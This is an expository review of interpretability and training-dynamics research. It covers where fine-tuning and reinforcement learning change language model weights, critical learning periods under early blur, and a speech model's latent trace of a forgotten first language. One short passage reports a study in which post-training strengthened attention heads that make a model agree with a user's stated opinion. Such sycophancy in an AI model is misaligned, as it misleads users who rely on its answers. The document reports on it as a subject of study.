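The size of a weight change does not necessarily match its effect on performance. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) had enough runs to compare the two in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*. They fine-tuned 12 base models of roughly 7 billion parameters on ten English datasets, including general instructions, code and mathematics, and produced 1,070 tuned models. Their main results cover ten of the base models.

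Harada and colleagues found that instruction tuning changed the weights more in layers closer to the output, as in OLMo 2. They correlated the size of the change at each depth with the improvement in accuracy, and the correlation was strongest about 60% of the way from input to output. From that depth onwards, the tuned models' activations varied along more dimensions than the base models' did, but there was hardly any difference in the lower half of the network.

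Harada and colleagues conclude that the middle layers play a pivotal role, but the correlation between changes in those layers and accuracy can only suggest this. The layers of one run train together, so the change in a middle layer may be a good indicator of how well the whole run went. The last layers may need large changes in every run, successful or not, to produce the format of the answers. The size of those changes would then predict little about accuracy, even if the changes were essential.

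The same experiments also give an idea of how much of the base model remains. Harada and colleagues compared the probabilities that 757 of the tuned models assigned to the same test questions. The models grouped almost perfectly by base model and only weakly by fine-tuning dataset. However, the training was fairly light, with 1,000 or 20,000 examples drawn from each dataset.

### Web text and instructions

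How different a base model and its tuned version appear also depends on the input. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared layers by their nearest neighbours. For each of 2,048 web texts, they found the ten other texts with the most similar activations in a given layer. Their score for two layers $f$ and $g$ is the average share of neighbours that the layers have in common:

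$$M_k(f,g) = \frac{1}{k\,|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \big|\,U_k(x,f) \cap U_k(x,g)\,\big|$$

$D$ is the set of texts, and $U_k(x,f)$ is the set of text $x$'s $k = 10$ nearest neighbours in layer $f$. Two unrelated layers would share about 0.5% of their neighbours by chance.

Wolfram and Schein applied this score to 24 models from five developers, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Layers at roughly the same relative depth in different models tended to have similar neighbours, and layers at different depths did not. For a text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared seven of ten neighbours, while layers 10 and 30 of the Llama model shared none. The overlap may have a superficial cause, since many of the neighbours in the Llama-Gemma comparison end with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter.

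If models from different companies are this similar, high similarity between a base model and its own tuned version is weak evidence that tuning preserved anything in particular that the base model learned. Much of the similarity could come from how language models in general organise text.

Wolfram and Schein also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B. On web text, the two were similar at matching layers throughout the network. On prompts from a test of instruction following, the similarity was much lower in the later layers, a change that web text alone would not have revealed. This is only one pair of models, but the result makes sense because both versions can continue a news article in much the same way, whereas an instruction calls for an answer that the base model may not give. Late layers prepare the next token, so some of the difference there may reflect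 what the models are about to write rather than what they represent about the prompt.

### When a prediction settles

Zhou (2026), in *The Convergence Gap*, asked how late in the network each version arrives at its own final prediction. He decoded a next-token distribution $p_\ell$ from every layer, using both the logit lens and the tuned lens, and measured its divergence from the model's final distribution $p_L$:

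$$\text{gap}_\ell = D_{\text{KL}}(p_\ell \,\|\, p_L)$$

If a layer gives two tokens probabilities of 50% each and the final layer gives them 90% and 10%, the gap is 0.51 nats (the unit of divergence when using natural logarithms). The gap compares layers within the same model, so a base model and its tuned version can have the same gap and predict different tokens.

In six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned model's intermediate predictions stayed further from its final prediction until later in the network. A difference in final confidence could produce this, so Zhou matched token positions on confidence, entropy and the margin between the top two tokens. The late gap was still larger in the tuned models, by 0.43 nats with the logit lens and 0.76 with the tuned lens. Some of the effect depends on the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's.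 On identical continuations, the tuned models' gap was larger than the base models' by 1.18 nats with the template and 0.55 without it.

Zhou then exchanged MLPs between the two versions, in early, middle and late windows that each covered about 40% of the layers. A graft puts the tuned MLPs into the base model, and a swap puts the base MLPs into the tuned model. The table shows how the gap in the last fifth of the network changed, in nats, averaged over five pairs:

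| Intervention | Early MLPs | Middle MLPs | Late MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graft into the base model | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.34 |
| Swap into the tuned model | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.51 |

Random changes of matched size to the late layers increased the gap by only 0.003, so disturbing the layers near the output doesn't by itself explain the delay. But the late window contains the layers in which Zhou measured the gap, which gives it an advantage over the other two windows. The graft result was also weaker in a follow-up with different windows, at +0.07 with a confidence interval that included zero. The late swap still reduced the gap, by 0.63, though a swap just before the late window also reduced it, by 0.38. Replacing the tuned late MLPs thus shortens the delay fairly reliably, but adding them to a base model may not be enough to create it.

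Zhou also examined text written by Gemma 3 4B, which he selected because the interventions had large effects on it. Blind comparisons favoured the intact tuned model over the one with base late MLPs on 94.7% of prompts that tested its manner as an assistant. With the base MLPs, accuracy fell only from 0.517 to 0.483 on 60 MMLU questions and rose from 0.850 to 0.925 on 40 reasoning problems. This suggests that the swap affected manner more than knowledge, although the knowledge tests were small.

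Zhou says these results don't show that the late MLPs are a self-contained module for following instructions, that the earlier layers are irrelevant, or that the late region begins at a sharp boundary. They also don't show that the convergence gap predicts behaviour across models.

In another paper, *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) tested how much the late layers depend on earlier ones by joining the earlier layers of one version of a model, base or tuned, to the late layers of the other. At the first position where the two versions chose different tokens, he measured how far the tuned late layers shifted the preference towards the tuned model's choice. Averaged over five pairs of models, the shift was 0.76 logits (the scores that softmax turns into probabilities) when the earlier layers came from the base model, and 2.44 when they came from the tuned model. About two-thirds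 of the late layers' effect therefore depended on changes in the earlier layers.

The effect of a tuned model's late layers doesn't always depend on whether the earlier layers were tuned too. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on mathematics, the late layers shifted the preference on maths prompts by 3.43 logits after the base model's earlier layers and by 3.28 after its own. To find out why models differ, Zhou trained models to answer in four formats, requested either in ordinary language or with made-up codes. The target answers were the same in both cases. With the codes, the late layers' dependence on earlier tuned layers was greater by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and by 4.18 in Llama 3.1 8B, although the size of the difference varied a lot between training runs. The same output can evidently require different changes in the earlier layers, depending on what the model has to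 recognise in the prompt.

### Content that remains but no longer reaches the answer

Even when a layer changes little, the model may stop using what the layer contains. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Linear probes two-thirds of the way through the network separated the two kinds of text well in every model. The models' answers often failed to separate them, and in 14 of 18 comparisons the post-trained version did worse than the base model.

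Laubrock scored the answers by $d'$, which is zero when a judge doesn't distinguish the two kinds and negative when the judge ranks them in the wrong order. Post-training lowered $d'$ by 0.34 on average. In OLMo 2, the score on textbook summaries fell from −0.12 to −0.50 during supervised fine-tuning and then hardly changed during preference training and reinforcement learning.

The probes show that the information was still available, but they don't show that the models preserved something learned in pretraining. A classifier that only counted words did at least as well as the probes, so the information was already easy to read from the input.

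The location of the change is harder to reconcile with the claim about late layers. In each of two models with a checkpoint for every stage of post-training, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. The weights responsible for the worse answers were in the early layers. On a different task, judging whether negated statements were true, post-training corrected poor answers through changes in the middle layers.

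*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also finds an influential change in early layers. It compares the attention heads that retrieve an answer with those that carry an opinion the user has stated. Post-training left the answer-retrieval heads almost unchanged but strengthened the opinion mechanism, which already existed after pretraining. The ten strongest early heads for opinions had an average effect of 0.116 in the tuned model, compared with 0.051 in the base model.

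### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning appears to change far fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after each kind of training. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Their reinforcement learning category included preference methods such as DPO, which trains a model to favour the better of two given answers.

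Nearly every weight matrix had a similar share of changed weights, so the changes were not concentrated in the late layers. Only the normalization layers stayed almost untouched. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, the models matched or beat the originals on every test and ended with nearly the same weights. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning changed 7-billion-parameter models by nearly the same amount at every depth. Supervised fine-tuning also substantially changed the output head, the final step that turns activations into token scores.

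Part of the sparsity comes from rounding. Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a format with about two to three significant digits. Near 0.02, the stored values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of 0.00003 disappears. Mukherjee and colleagues also counted any difference of up to 0.00001 as no change, which hides real changes in very small weights. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a criterion that scales with the size of the weight. By that criterion, 54% of the weights in DeepScaleR, a small reasoning model, were unchanged, compared with the 77% that Wu and colleagues found using the fixed threshold.

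The difference between the two kinds of training remained in the models Zhu and colleagues examined, where 36% to 92% of weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 19% after supervised fine-tuning. But the sparsity largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning normally needs small steps because larger ones make it unstable. The optimiser also matters. In *Do We Need Adam?* (2026), plain gradient descent changed far fewer weights than the usual AdamW. Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because separate runs from one base model changed overlapping sets of weights more often than chance would predict.

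Supervised fine-tuning can be sparse too. The models that Wu and colleagues list include one that kept 60% of its weights after supervised training and another that kept only 47% after reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that the main factor is how closely the training answers resemble what the model would write anyway. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, give a mathematical reason. For each weight $i$, they define the Fisher value $F_i$, which measures how sensitive the model's own answers are to that weight, and prove a limit on the average training gradient $g_i$:

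$$|g_i| \le s\,\sqrt{F_i}$$

In reinforcement learning, $s$ is the typical spread of the rewards for answers to the same prompt. In supervised fine-tuning, it measures the mismatch between the example answers and the model's own. If a model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and only A earns a reward of 1, then $s$ is 0.3 in reinforcement learning. For the same model in supervised fine-tuning, $s$ is 0.33 if the training examples contain A 80% of the time, and 2.67 if they contain it only 10% of the time. When $s$ is small, only weights with a high Fisher value can receive large gradients. A larger $s$ allows large gradients on many more weights but doesn't guarantee them.

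In comparisons that start from the same base model, reinforcement learning still changes the model less than supervised fine-tuning does. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports much smaller weight changes from reinforcement learning when both methods use the same amount of data and number of steps. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026), supervised fine-tuning added many features specific to the tuned model, while reinforcement learning largely preserved the base model's features.

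Even when weight changes are spread evenly over the network, their effect on activations may peak well before the output. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) finds that after reinforcement learning, activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B are reorganised most near layer 12, while the early and late layers stay comparatively stable. In models that process images and text, *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) places the gains in the middle to late layers.

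## Blurred images and critical learning periods

Comparing a model before and after tuning shows what later training usually changes, but not whether it could undo a bad start. The best-known evidence that it can't comes from image classifiers trained on blurred pictures and then on clear ones. The damage lasts under the original training schedule but nearly disappears if the experimenter raises the learning rate (the size of each training step) when the pictures become clear.

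### Blur first, clear pictures later

In biology, a critical period is a stretch of early life in which a temporary sensory problem can do permanent damage. A child born with a cataract, for example, may never regain normal vision in that eye if surgery comes too late. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017; conference version 2019), Achille, Rovere and Soatto looked for the same effect in deep networks. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 pictures, which measure 32 × 32 pixels. For the first $N$ epochs (passes through the training data), they blurred each picture by shrinking it to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarging it again. They then trained on clear pictures for 160 epochs, whatever the value of $N$.

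Final accuracy fell as $N$ grew. When the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network made up to three times as many errors as one trained only on clear pictures. To find the most sensitive stage, Achille and colleagues also blurred the pictures for 40 epochs at different points in training. The blur did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, while an undisturbed network would still have been improving quickly. A blur that began late in training did little or no harm.

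Other flaws in early training did less harm than blur. Networks first trained on upside-down pictures, or with the class labels swapped, soon reached normal accuracy once the flaw was corrected. Starting with random noise instead of pictures did lasting harm, though. Achille and colleagues suggest that blur is worse than noise because the network learns from blurred pictures that pictures have no fine structure, whereas it learns nothing about them from noise.

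The effect of blur also appeared in a residual network and in a network without convolutions trained on handwritten digits, and it was stronger in deeper networks. Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, found something similar with faces. They trained one network for 500 epochs on a mixture of sharp and blurred faces, and another for 250 epochs on blurred faces followed by the same 500 epochs. The second network was less accurate despite the extra training.

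Early blur can also have benefits. In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, Raj and Gandhi (2025) reduced the blur in steps over the first fifth of training and kept including some blurred pictures afterwards. A residual network's error on clean pictures rose from 5.24% to 6.92%, but its error on pictures damaged by noise, fog and similar effects fell from 25.03% to 18.78%. But most of that gain doesn't require a blurred start. In a separate set of runs, blurring 20% of the pictures throughout training gave an error of 18.02% on damaged pictures, compared with 17.58% for the gradual method.

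### Fisher information

To explain the critical period, Achille and colleagues measured the network's Fisher information, which adds up the Fisher values of all its weights and so shows how sensitive its predictions are to small changes in them. Let $p_w(y|x)$ be the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to class $y$ for picture $x$. The total over all weights is

$$\text{tr}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w(y|x)} \left\lVert \nabla_w \log p_w(y|x) \right\rVert^2$$

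The classes $y$ in this average come from the network's own predictions, so the correct labels play no part.

In a network trained on clear pictures, Fisher information rose steeply and then fell, while accuracy levelled off, improving only slightly. Sensitivity to blur rose and fell at about the same time. Achille and colleagues infer that the network first builds strong connections and then prunes the redundant ones, after which it can no longer redistribute information between its layers. When the early pictures were blurred, Fisher information rose higher and stayed higher even after the blur had gone.

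The match in timing is suggestive, but it is a correlation. The two curves also have different shapes, and Achille and colleagues fitted one to the other using an exponential function with three adjustable constants. A fall in Fisher information also needn't mean that a network has become rigid. Take a classifier with two classes and a single weight $w$, which gives the first class a probability of $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. Its Fisher information is $p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 to about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99, simply because the classifier has become more confident.

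In *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020) tested the role of Fisher information by changing it directly. Training with a learning rate 10 to 30 times smaller than the best one produced a large early peak in Fisher information and lower accuracy on new images. Adding a penalty that kept Fisher information low raised a small convolutional network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.3% to 79.7%, above the 76.9% reached with the best learning rate and no penalty. The penalty had to start early in training to close the gap between the two learning rates. Early Fisher information therefore seems to influence final accuracy, but these experiments involved no blur and don't show that the later fall in Fisher information ends a critical period.

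### A race between two pathways

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, looked for critical periods in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically. A deep linear network only multiplies its input by one matrix after another, so it can compute only what a single matrix could. Training it is nevertheless more complicated than training a single matrix, because the effect of changing one layer depends on all the others.

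Their first model has two pathways, A and B, like two eyes, and adds their outputs together. Suppose the correct total strength of some feature is $s$, and the pathways currently contribute $K_a$ and $K_b$. If each pathway has $D$ layers that start out equally strong, the equations of Kleinman and colleagues reduce to

$$\frac{dK_a}{dt} \propto D\,K_a^{\,2-2/D}\,(s - K_a - K_b)$$

and the same for B with $K_b$ in front. The bracket is the remaining error, which both pathways share. The factor before it makes a pathway learn faster the more it has already learned, unless $D$ is 1. With one layer, the exponent is zero and both pathways grow at the same rate. With two layers, a pathway that is ten times stronger grows ten times faster, and with four layers it grows about 32 times faster.

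Suppose $s$ is 10, both pathways start at 0.01, and an experimenter blocks learning in B until A has reached 5. Solving the equations gives these final contributions:

| Layers per pathway | Pathway A | Pathway B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 9.98 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 9.99 | 0.01 |

If the experimenter waits until both pathways have reached 5, blocking B changes nothing, because there is no error left to learn from.

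Kleinman and colleagues confirmed the pattern by training a network with four layers in each pathway. When they blocked B for the first 150 epochs, A learned all the features. Blocking B in the middle of training affected only the features the network had not yet learned, and blocking it near the end had almost no effect. In another run, they blocked B at the start and permanently removed one feature from A. Once unblocked, B learned exactly that feature. B could therefore still learn, and it learned nothing when A had all the features because there was no error left to correct.

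In this model the two contributions always add up to the right total, so the early block changes the share each one provides but not the network's output. To study harm to the output, Kleinman and colleagues used matrix completion, in which a network fills in the missing entries of a table. They trained it first on a 100 × 100 table built from ten underlying patterns and then on one built from five. With 2,000 known entries, long training on the first table made the network's guesses about the second worse, especially with three layers rather than two. With 3,000 or 4,000 known entries, the harm disappeared. When data are scarce, many solutions fit them, and early training influences which one the network finds.

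Networks with nonlinear layers also show competition between pathways. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022) gave the left and right halves of each picture to separate pathways and blurred the right half at first. If the blur lasted long enough, the units in the last hidden layer still responded only to the left half after 180 epochs of clear pictures. Accuracy suffered less, because the left half alone was often enough to identify the object. In a video model that had to combine two frames, early training on mismatched frames cut final accuracy by up to 20%. The harm largely disappeared when the model spent the first stage reconstructing hidden parts of the frames instead of classifying them. This is evidence that a critical period depends on the training objective as well as on depth and data.

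### Restarting the learning rate

Achille and colleagues wrote that the network could not recover from the damage "no matter how much additional training is performed". But in their main experiment, the learning rate began at 0.05 and fell by 3% per epoch, including during the blurred phase. If the blur ended at epoch 100, the network started on clear pictures with a learning rate of about 0.0024. It then trained on as many clear pictures as the comparison network, but at less than a twentieth of the learning rate.

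They also trained with a constant learning rate to check whether the falling rate was responsible, and still found a critical period. The decline therefore isn't necessary for the effect. But the constant rate was 0.001, which the falling schedule reaches only after about 128 epochs, so the check doesn't show what larger steps could repair.

Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, tested this by repeating the blur experiment on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a residual network. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by 3% per epoch. As in the original experiment, each network got 160 epochs of clear pictures. His accuracies were about one percentage point lower than the original ones, but accuracy still dropped after a long blur. When he reset the learning rate to 0.1 as the blur ended, the drop almost disappeared.

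Restarting at a higher learning rate gave better recovery. Restarting at 0.001 after 20 or 40 epochs of blur made the result worse, as one would expect, because the ordinary schedule would still have been at about 0.054 or 0.030, respectively.

Pawlak applied the same remedy to warm-starting, or training a network on part of a dataset and then continuing on all of it. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, had found that this can lower accuracy even when all the pictures are clear. A residual network that trained first on half of its CIFAR-10 training data and then on all of it reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 56.2% for one that trained on the full set from the start. Pawlak used only 1,000 pictures, or 2% of the data, in the first stage. Without a restart, this did more damage than blur, but resetting the learning rate to 0.1 closed the gap completely.

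Earlier and later work on warm-starting supports this result. Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*, found that a tenfold higher learning rate in the second stage reduced the gap substantially. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, closed it in networks that had started with 10% or 50% of CIFAR-10, but only when they also stopped the weights from growing. In many networks, multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change the output, so what matters is the size of a step relative to the size of the weights:

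$$\text{effective learning rate} = \frac{\text{learning rate}}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

With plain gradient descent, if the weights double in size, the same learning rate has only a quarter of the effect. Learning can therefore slow down as the weights grow, even if the learning rate stays constant. This is one cause of loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn new things as training goes on.

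The blur experiment thus shows that 160 epochs of clear pictures do not correct the damage under this training schedule, but not that the damage cannot be corrected. Some damage may still be harder to repair, since a small gap remained after blur even with the restart, and Pawlak reports that damage confined to certain classes responded less well. His tests also cover only one network design and one dataset.

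The large steps in a restart can erase useful early learning along with the harmful kind. Ash and Adams tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size, and found warm-started networks that did as well as fresh ones. But those networks took about as long to train as the fresh ones. They had recovered largely by forgetting the first stage, since their final weights were little like their weights at the start of the second stage.

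### Which layers are hard to revise

An upside-down photograph has much the same edges and textures as an upright one, arranged differently. A network that switches from one to the other can keep most of its edge filters and relearn how the parts fit together. Blur, by contrast, removes fine detail. *Lost but not erased* (2026), a study of speech models, draws this contrast, noting that a flip preserves fine-grained spatial statistics. The natural guess is that features near the input are harder to revise than those near the output.

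Two observations by Achille and colleagues bear on that guess, but they point to different layers. The first layer's filters learned only smooth patterns from blurred pictures and stayed smooth when the blur ended after the critical period, which fits a problem at the input. But when they measured Fisher information in each layer, the lowest layers seemed almost unaffected. The middle layers, which normally have the most Fisher information, remained underdeveloped after a long blur, while the upper layers had more than usual. Fisher information measures how strongly the output depends on a layer's weights, not what its filters detect, so the two results are compatible, but neither shows which layer prevents recovery.

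Besides affecting different levels of features, blur and flip differ in how much information they keep. Shrinking a picture to 8 × 8 pixels leaves one-sixteenth of the pixels, whereas a flip loses no information. Warm-starting helps to separate these two differences, because it begins with a small set of clear pictures that have normal edges and textures but lack variety. Under the falling schedule, warm-starting did more lasting harm than blur, so a bad start can leave a deficit without distorting low-level detail.

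For warm-starting, Berariu and colleagues tested the layers directly by resetting different parts of a ResNet-18 to random weights before the second stage. They could close the gap only by resetting all but a few of the lowest layers. Lyle and colleagues varied the learning rate by layer and found that the rate for the final, classifying layer made no noticeable difference as long as the rate for the layers below it stayed the same. These results suggest that the problem lies in the upper hidden layers, whereas the contrast between blur and flip points to the lower ones. Blur may well affect different layers than warm-starting does, but Achille and colleagues did not reset or retrain individual layers after the blur, and Pawlak restarted the whole network at once.

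## A speech model that forgets its first language

Blurred pictures early in training can do lasting harm, but those experiments didn't establish which layers keep the effect. *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tests how long early learning lasts and where in the network it remains, by training speech recognition models on one language and then switching them abruptly to another. The models soon lost the first language, but later relearned it 14% faster than models learning it for the first time. The weights must have kept a latent trace of the language after the models could no longer use it, and this trace seems to lie mainly in the layers nearest the input.

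### International adoptees

The design imitates the experience of children adopted into a family that speaks another language, who usually forget their birth language completely. In *Early development of abstract language knowledge*, Choi, Cutler and Broersma (2017) tested 29 Dutch adults who had been adopted from Korea as children. The adoptees and 29 Dutch controls practised telling apart three Korean consonants that are hard for Dutch listeners. Both groups started out equally poor at this, but the adoptees improved faster, even though they recognised no more Korean childhood words than the controls in a later vocabulary test. Psychologists call such faster relearning savings. It is evidence of a latent trace, because someone with no trace should learn no faster than a beginner.

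A trace can also be detected without practice. Norrman, Bylund and Thierry (2021), in *Irreversible specialization for speech perception in early international adoptees*, recorded brain responses in adults who had been adopted from China into Sweden as young children. More than 15 years after the move, their brains responded more strongly to a change of Mandarin tone than to a change of Swedish vowel. Native Chinese speakers showed the same difference, but native Swedish speakers did not.

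The usual explanation is a critical period set by the maturing brain. A network doesn't mature, so if it shows the same effects, learning alone can produce them.

### From German to French

Plantinga and colleagues used about 1,000 hours of recordings in each of French, German and English. Their model has a 12-layer encoder, which turns sound into vectors, and a six-layer decoder, which writes the transcript token by token from those vectors and the text so far. In most experiments, they trained the model on the first language for 8,400 updates, or five passes through the data. At that point, a model trained on German got 13.8% of words wrong, compared with about 6% after full training. When they switched to the second language, they kept all the model's weights and changed only the recordings and the tokenizer.

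In the main example, the model learned German and then French. The comparison models learned only German, only French, or English and then French. The English–French model controls for the effect of switching languages, since it also switched but never learned German.

Plantinga and colleagues tracked the loss of German by connecting the changing encoder to the old German decoder. Within 4,000 updates, accuracy at predicting the next token fell to 25.9%. The decoder scored 25.4% with shuffled audio, so by then it was predicting from the preceding text alone. French accuracy reached 80% in 30% fewer updates than in the French-only model. It ended at 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for the French-only model after the same total number of updates.

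The fall to 25.9% shows that the old decoder could no longer use the encoder's output, but the encoder might still have held some of what it learned from German in a different format. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in a text model, OLMo 2 1B. During fine-tuning on facts about invented people, the model's recall of older facts collapsed and then partly recovered without any retraining on them. Removing a single direction from the update to each weight matrix largely undid the collapse, while removing a random direction had no effect. The training had mostly hidden the old facts, although a slower and more lasting loss followed.

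### Traces in the first four layers

To find out what remained of German, Plantinga and colleagues froze the models and trained linear probes to identify the speech sounds (phonemes) in German recordings. In every model, the probes did best in layers 5 to 8. The German–French model's advantage over the French-only model was largest in layers 1 to 4, smaller in layers 5 to 8, and absent in layers 9 to 12.

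They repeated the probes for all six ordered pairs of the three languages. Models that had once learned the tested language did better than the controls in both layers 1 to 4 and layers 5 to 8, with a p-value of 0.016 for each group of layers. That is the lowest value their test can give with six pairs, so these models must have done better in all six. But the pairs aren't independent, because they all come from the same three languages.

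RSA found the trace of German in similar layers. Plantinga and colleagues compared how each model's layers arranged 500 German recordings. The lower baseline was the similarity between a German-only and a French-only model, and the upper baseline was the similarity between two models of the same language. After about 15,000 updates on French, the German–French model stopped drifting away from the German-only model. In layers 1 to 4, its similarity to the German-only model stayed 8.3% of the way from the lower baseline to the upper one (95% confidence interval 2.9% to 13.7%). The higher layers showed almost no trace.

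The English–French control scored 6.3%, with an interval of 2.4% to 10.2%. English and German are both Germanic languages, so early training on either may leave features that suit German sounds. The control's interval overlaps so much with the German–French model's that RSA can't show whether the German–French model retained anything specific to German.

### Relearning and exchanged layers

The relearning test separates the two much better. Plantinga and colleagues trained the finished models on German and counted the steps each needed to reach 70% accuracy. The German–French model needed 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only model (interval 12.3% to 16.2%) and 12.8% fewer than the control (10.9% to 14.8%). If the French-only model took 1,000 steps, the German–French model would take 857 and the control about 983. Early English therefore saved hardly any steps, although its RSA trace was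 three-quarters as large as German's, so the size of an RSA trace is evidently a poor guide to how much early training helps relearning.

The decoder had also learned German, and its knowledge of German text could explain some of the faster relearning, so the speed alone doesn't show where the trace is. To test the encoder's role causally, Plantinga and colleagues swapped blocks of encoder layers between the German–French and French-only models. They briefly trained parts of the swapped layers on French so that the blocks would work with the layers around them, then repeated the relearning test.

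Exchanging layers 1 to 4 reduced the advantage most, but it is less clear by how much. Plantinga and colleagues write in the abstract that the advantage "disappeared", but in the introduction that the exchange removed "a significant fraction" of it. In the results, they say only that it left "the smallest gap", which they plot without giving a percentage.

Even if the advantage disappeared completely, the first four layers need not hold the whole trace, because the exchange went both ways. Let $e$ be the part of the advantage that comes from the exchanged layers and $r$ the part that comes from the rest of the model. If the two parts simply add up, then

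$$\text{gap before} = r + e, \qquad \text{gap after} = r - e$$

If all 14 points came from layers 1 to 4, exchanging those layers would put the French-only model 14 points ahead. A gap of zero would mean that $e$ and $r$ are equal, so these layers would account for only half of the advantage. They would still contribute more than either of the other two blocks. That would be good causal evidence that the trace lies mainly in the early layers, but not that it lies only there.

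### Why early layers might keep a trace

Plantinga and colleagues argue that early layers resist change because later layers build speech sounds and words out of the simple acoustic patterns that early layers detect. A change near the input could therefore disrupt everything above it, while a change near the output affects much less. On this account, training on French reuses the early layers with small changes and overwrites the late ones.

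A simpler explanation is that the early layers needed little change to process French. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained image classifiers on five classes of CIFAR-10 and then on the other five. Freezing the lowest layers during the second task hardly affected accuracy on it, so those layers were already good enough. Resetting the highest layers to their state before the second task restored much of the accuracy on the first, far more than resetting the lowest layers did. The German–French model ended only 0.1 points behind the French-only model, so its trace of German caused almost no error that further training could correct.

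Both explanations predict a trace in the early layers, but they differ on how hard it would be to remove. If the trace remained only because later training did not work against it, training designed to remove it might succeed easily. A better test would use a second language for which the old features worked badly, since French, German and English share many sounds.

A falling learning rate, which caused most of the lasting damage from blur, can't explain this trace. Plantinga and colleagues raised the rate over 12,000 updates and then kept it constant, so training on French reached larger steps than training on German ever had. They describe the model's plasticity as fixed, but a constant rate doesn't quite guarantee that, because steps become smaller relative to the weights if the weights grow.

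The trace also depended on how long the first language lasted. For this comparison, they used a score that leaves out the upper baseline:

$$\text{trace} = \frac{\text{RSA}(\text{switched}, \text{first only}) - \text{RSA}(\text{first only}, \text{second only})}{1 - \text{RSA}(\text{first only}, \text{second only})}$$

If the similarities were 0.63 and 0.60, for example, the trace would be 0.03/0.40, or 7.5%. Averaged over four language pairs, the trace rose from about 4% after 3,400 updates on the first language to about 8% after 5,000, and had begun to decline by 8,400. The early layers presumably learn too little in a short first stage to retain much. The later decline is harder to explain, and Plantinga and colleagues didn't test a cause. It was also small, and the trace kept growing in one pair, English to French. The learning rate was still rising over this range, from 28% to 70% of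 its maximum, so the models trained longer on the first language also took larger steps.

These experiments vary the length of the first stage but not its position in training. A model that learned French, then German for 8,400 updates, and then French again might relearn German just as quickly. Without that comparison, the results show that past learning can persist, but not that learning at the start persists better than learning in the middle. Most tests also used only three to seven runs.

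The match with human adoptees is incomplete too. Choi and colleagues trained people only to hear the Korean consonants, yet the adoptees' pronunciation also improved more than the controls'. Adoptees who had left Korea before they were six months old did as well as those who had left after 17 months. A trace of simple acoustic patterns doesn't easily explain these results, and Choi and colleagues conclude that the adoptees retained abstract knowledge of the sounds. The speech model only transcribes, so it can't be used to test this.

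### Second languages in other models

Studies that measure only performance have found no critical period. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, trained the text models GPT-2 and RoBERTa on one language and then on another, with 600 million tokens of each. The models lost almost all of the first language, even when training was extended from six passes per language to 48. They learned the second language at least as well as models that alternated between the two from the start. Only a penalty on changing weights that mattered for the first language made the models behave like human adults, who keep their first language but learn a new one less well.

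This doesn't conflict with the speech results, since Plantinga and colleagues also found that the first language disappeared from the model's output and that the second reached a normal level. Constantinescu and colleagues didn't compare layers or measure the speed of relearning, but one of their results could be a sign of savings. After the switch away from English, scores fell more on a direct test of English grammar than on GLUE, a set of tasks that involves fine-tuning on English. The models may have relearned some English during that fine-tuning, but ordinary new learning could also explain the smaller drop.

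In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) trained HuBERT, a model that learns from recordings without transcripts, on speech addressed to children. The longer the model trained on its first language, the more of it the model forgot after switching to a second. But they tested only the ninth layer, so they could have missed a trace of the first language in layers nearer the input.

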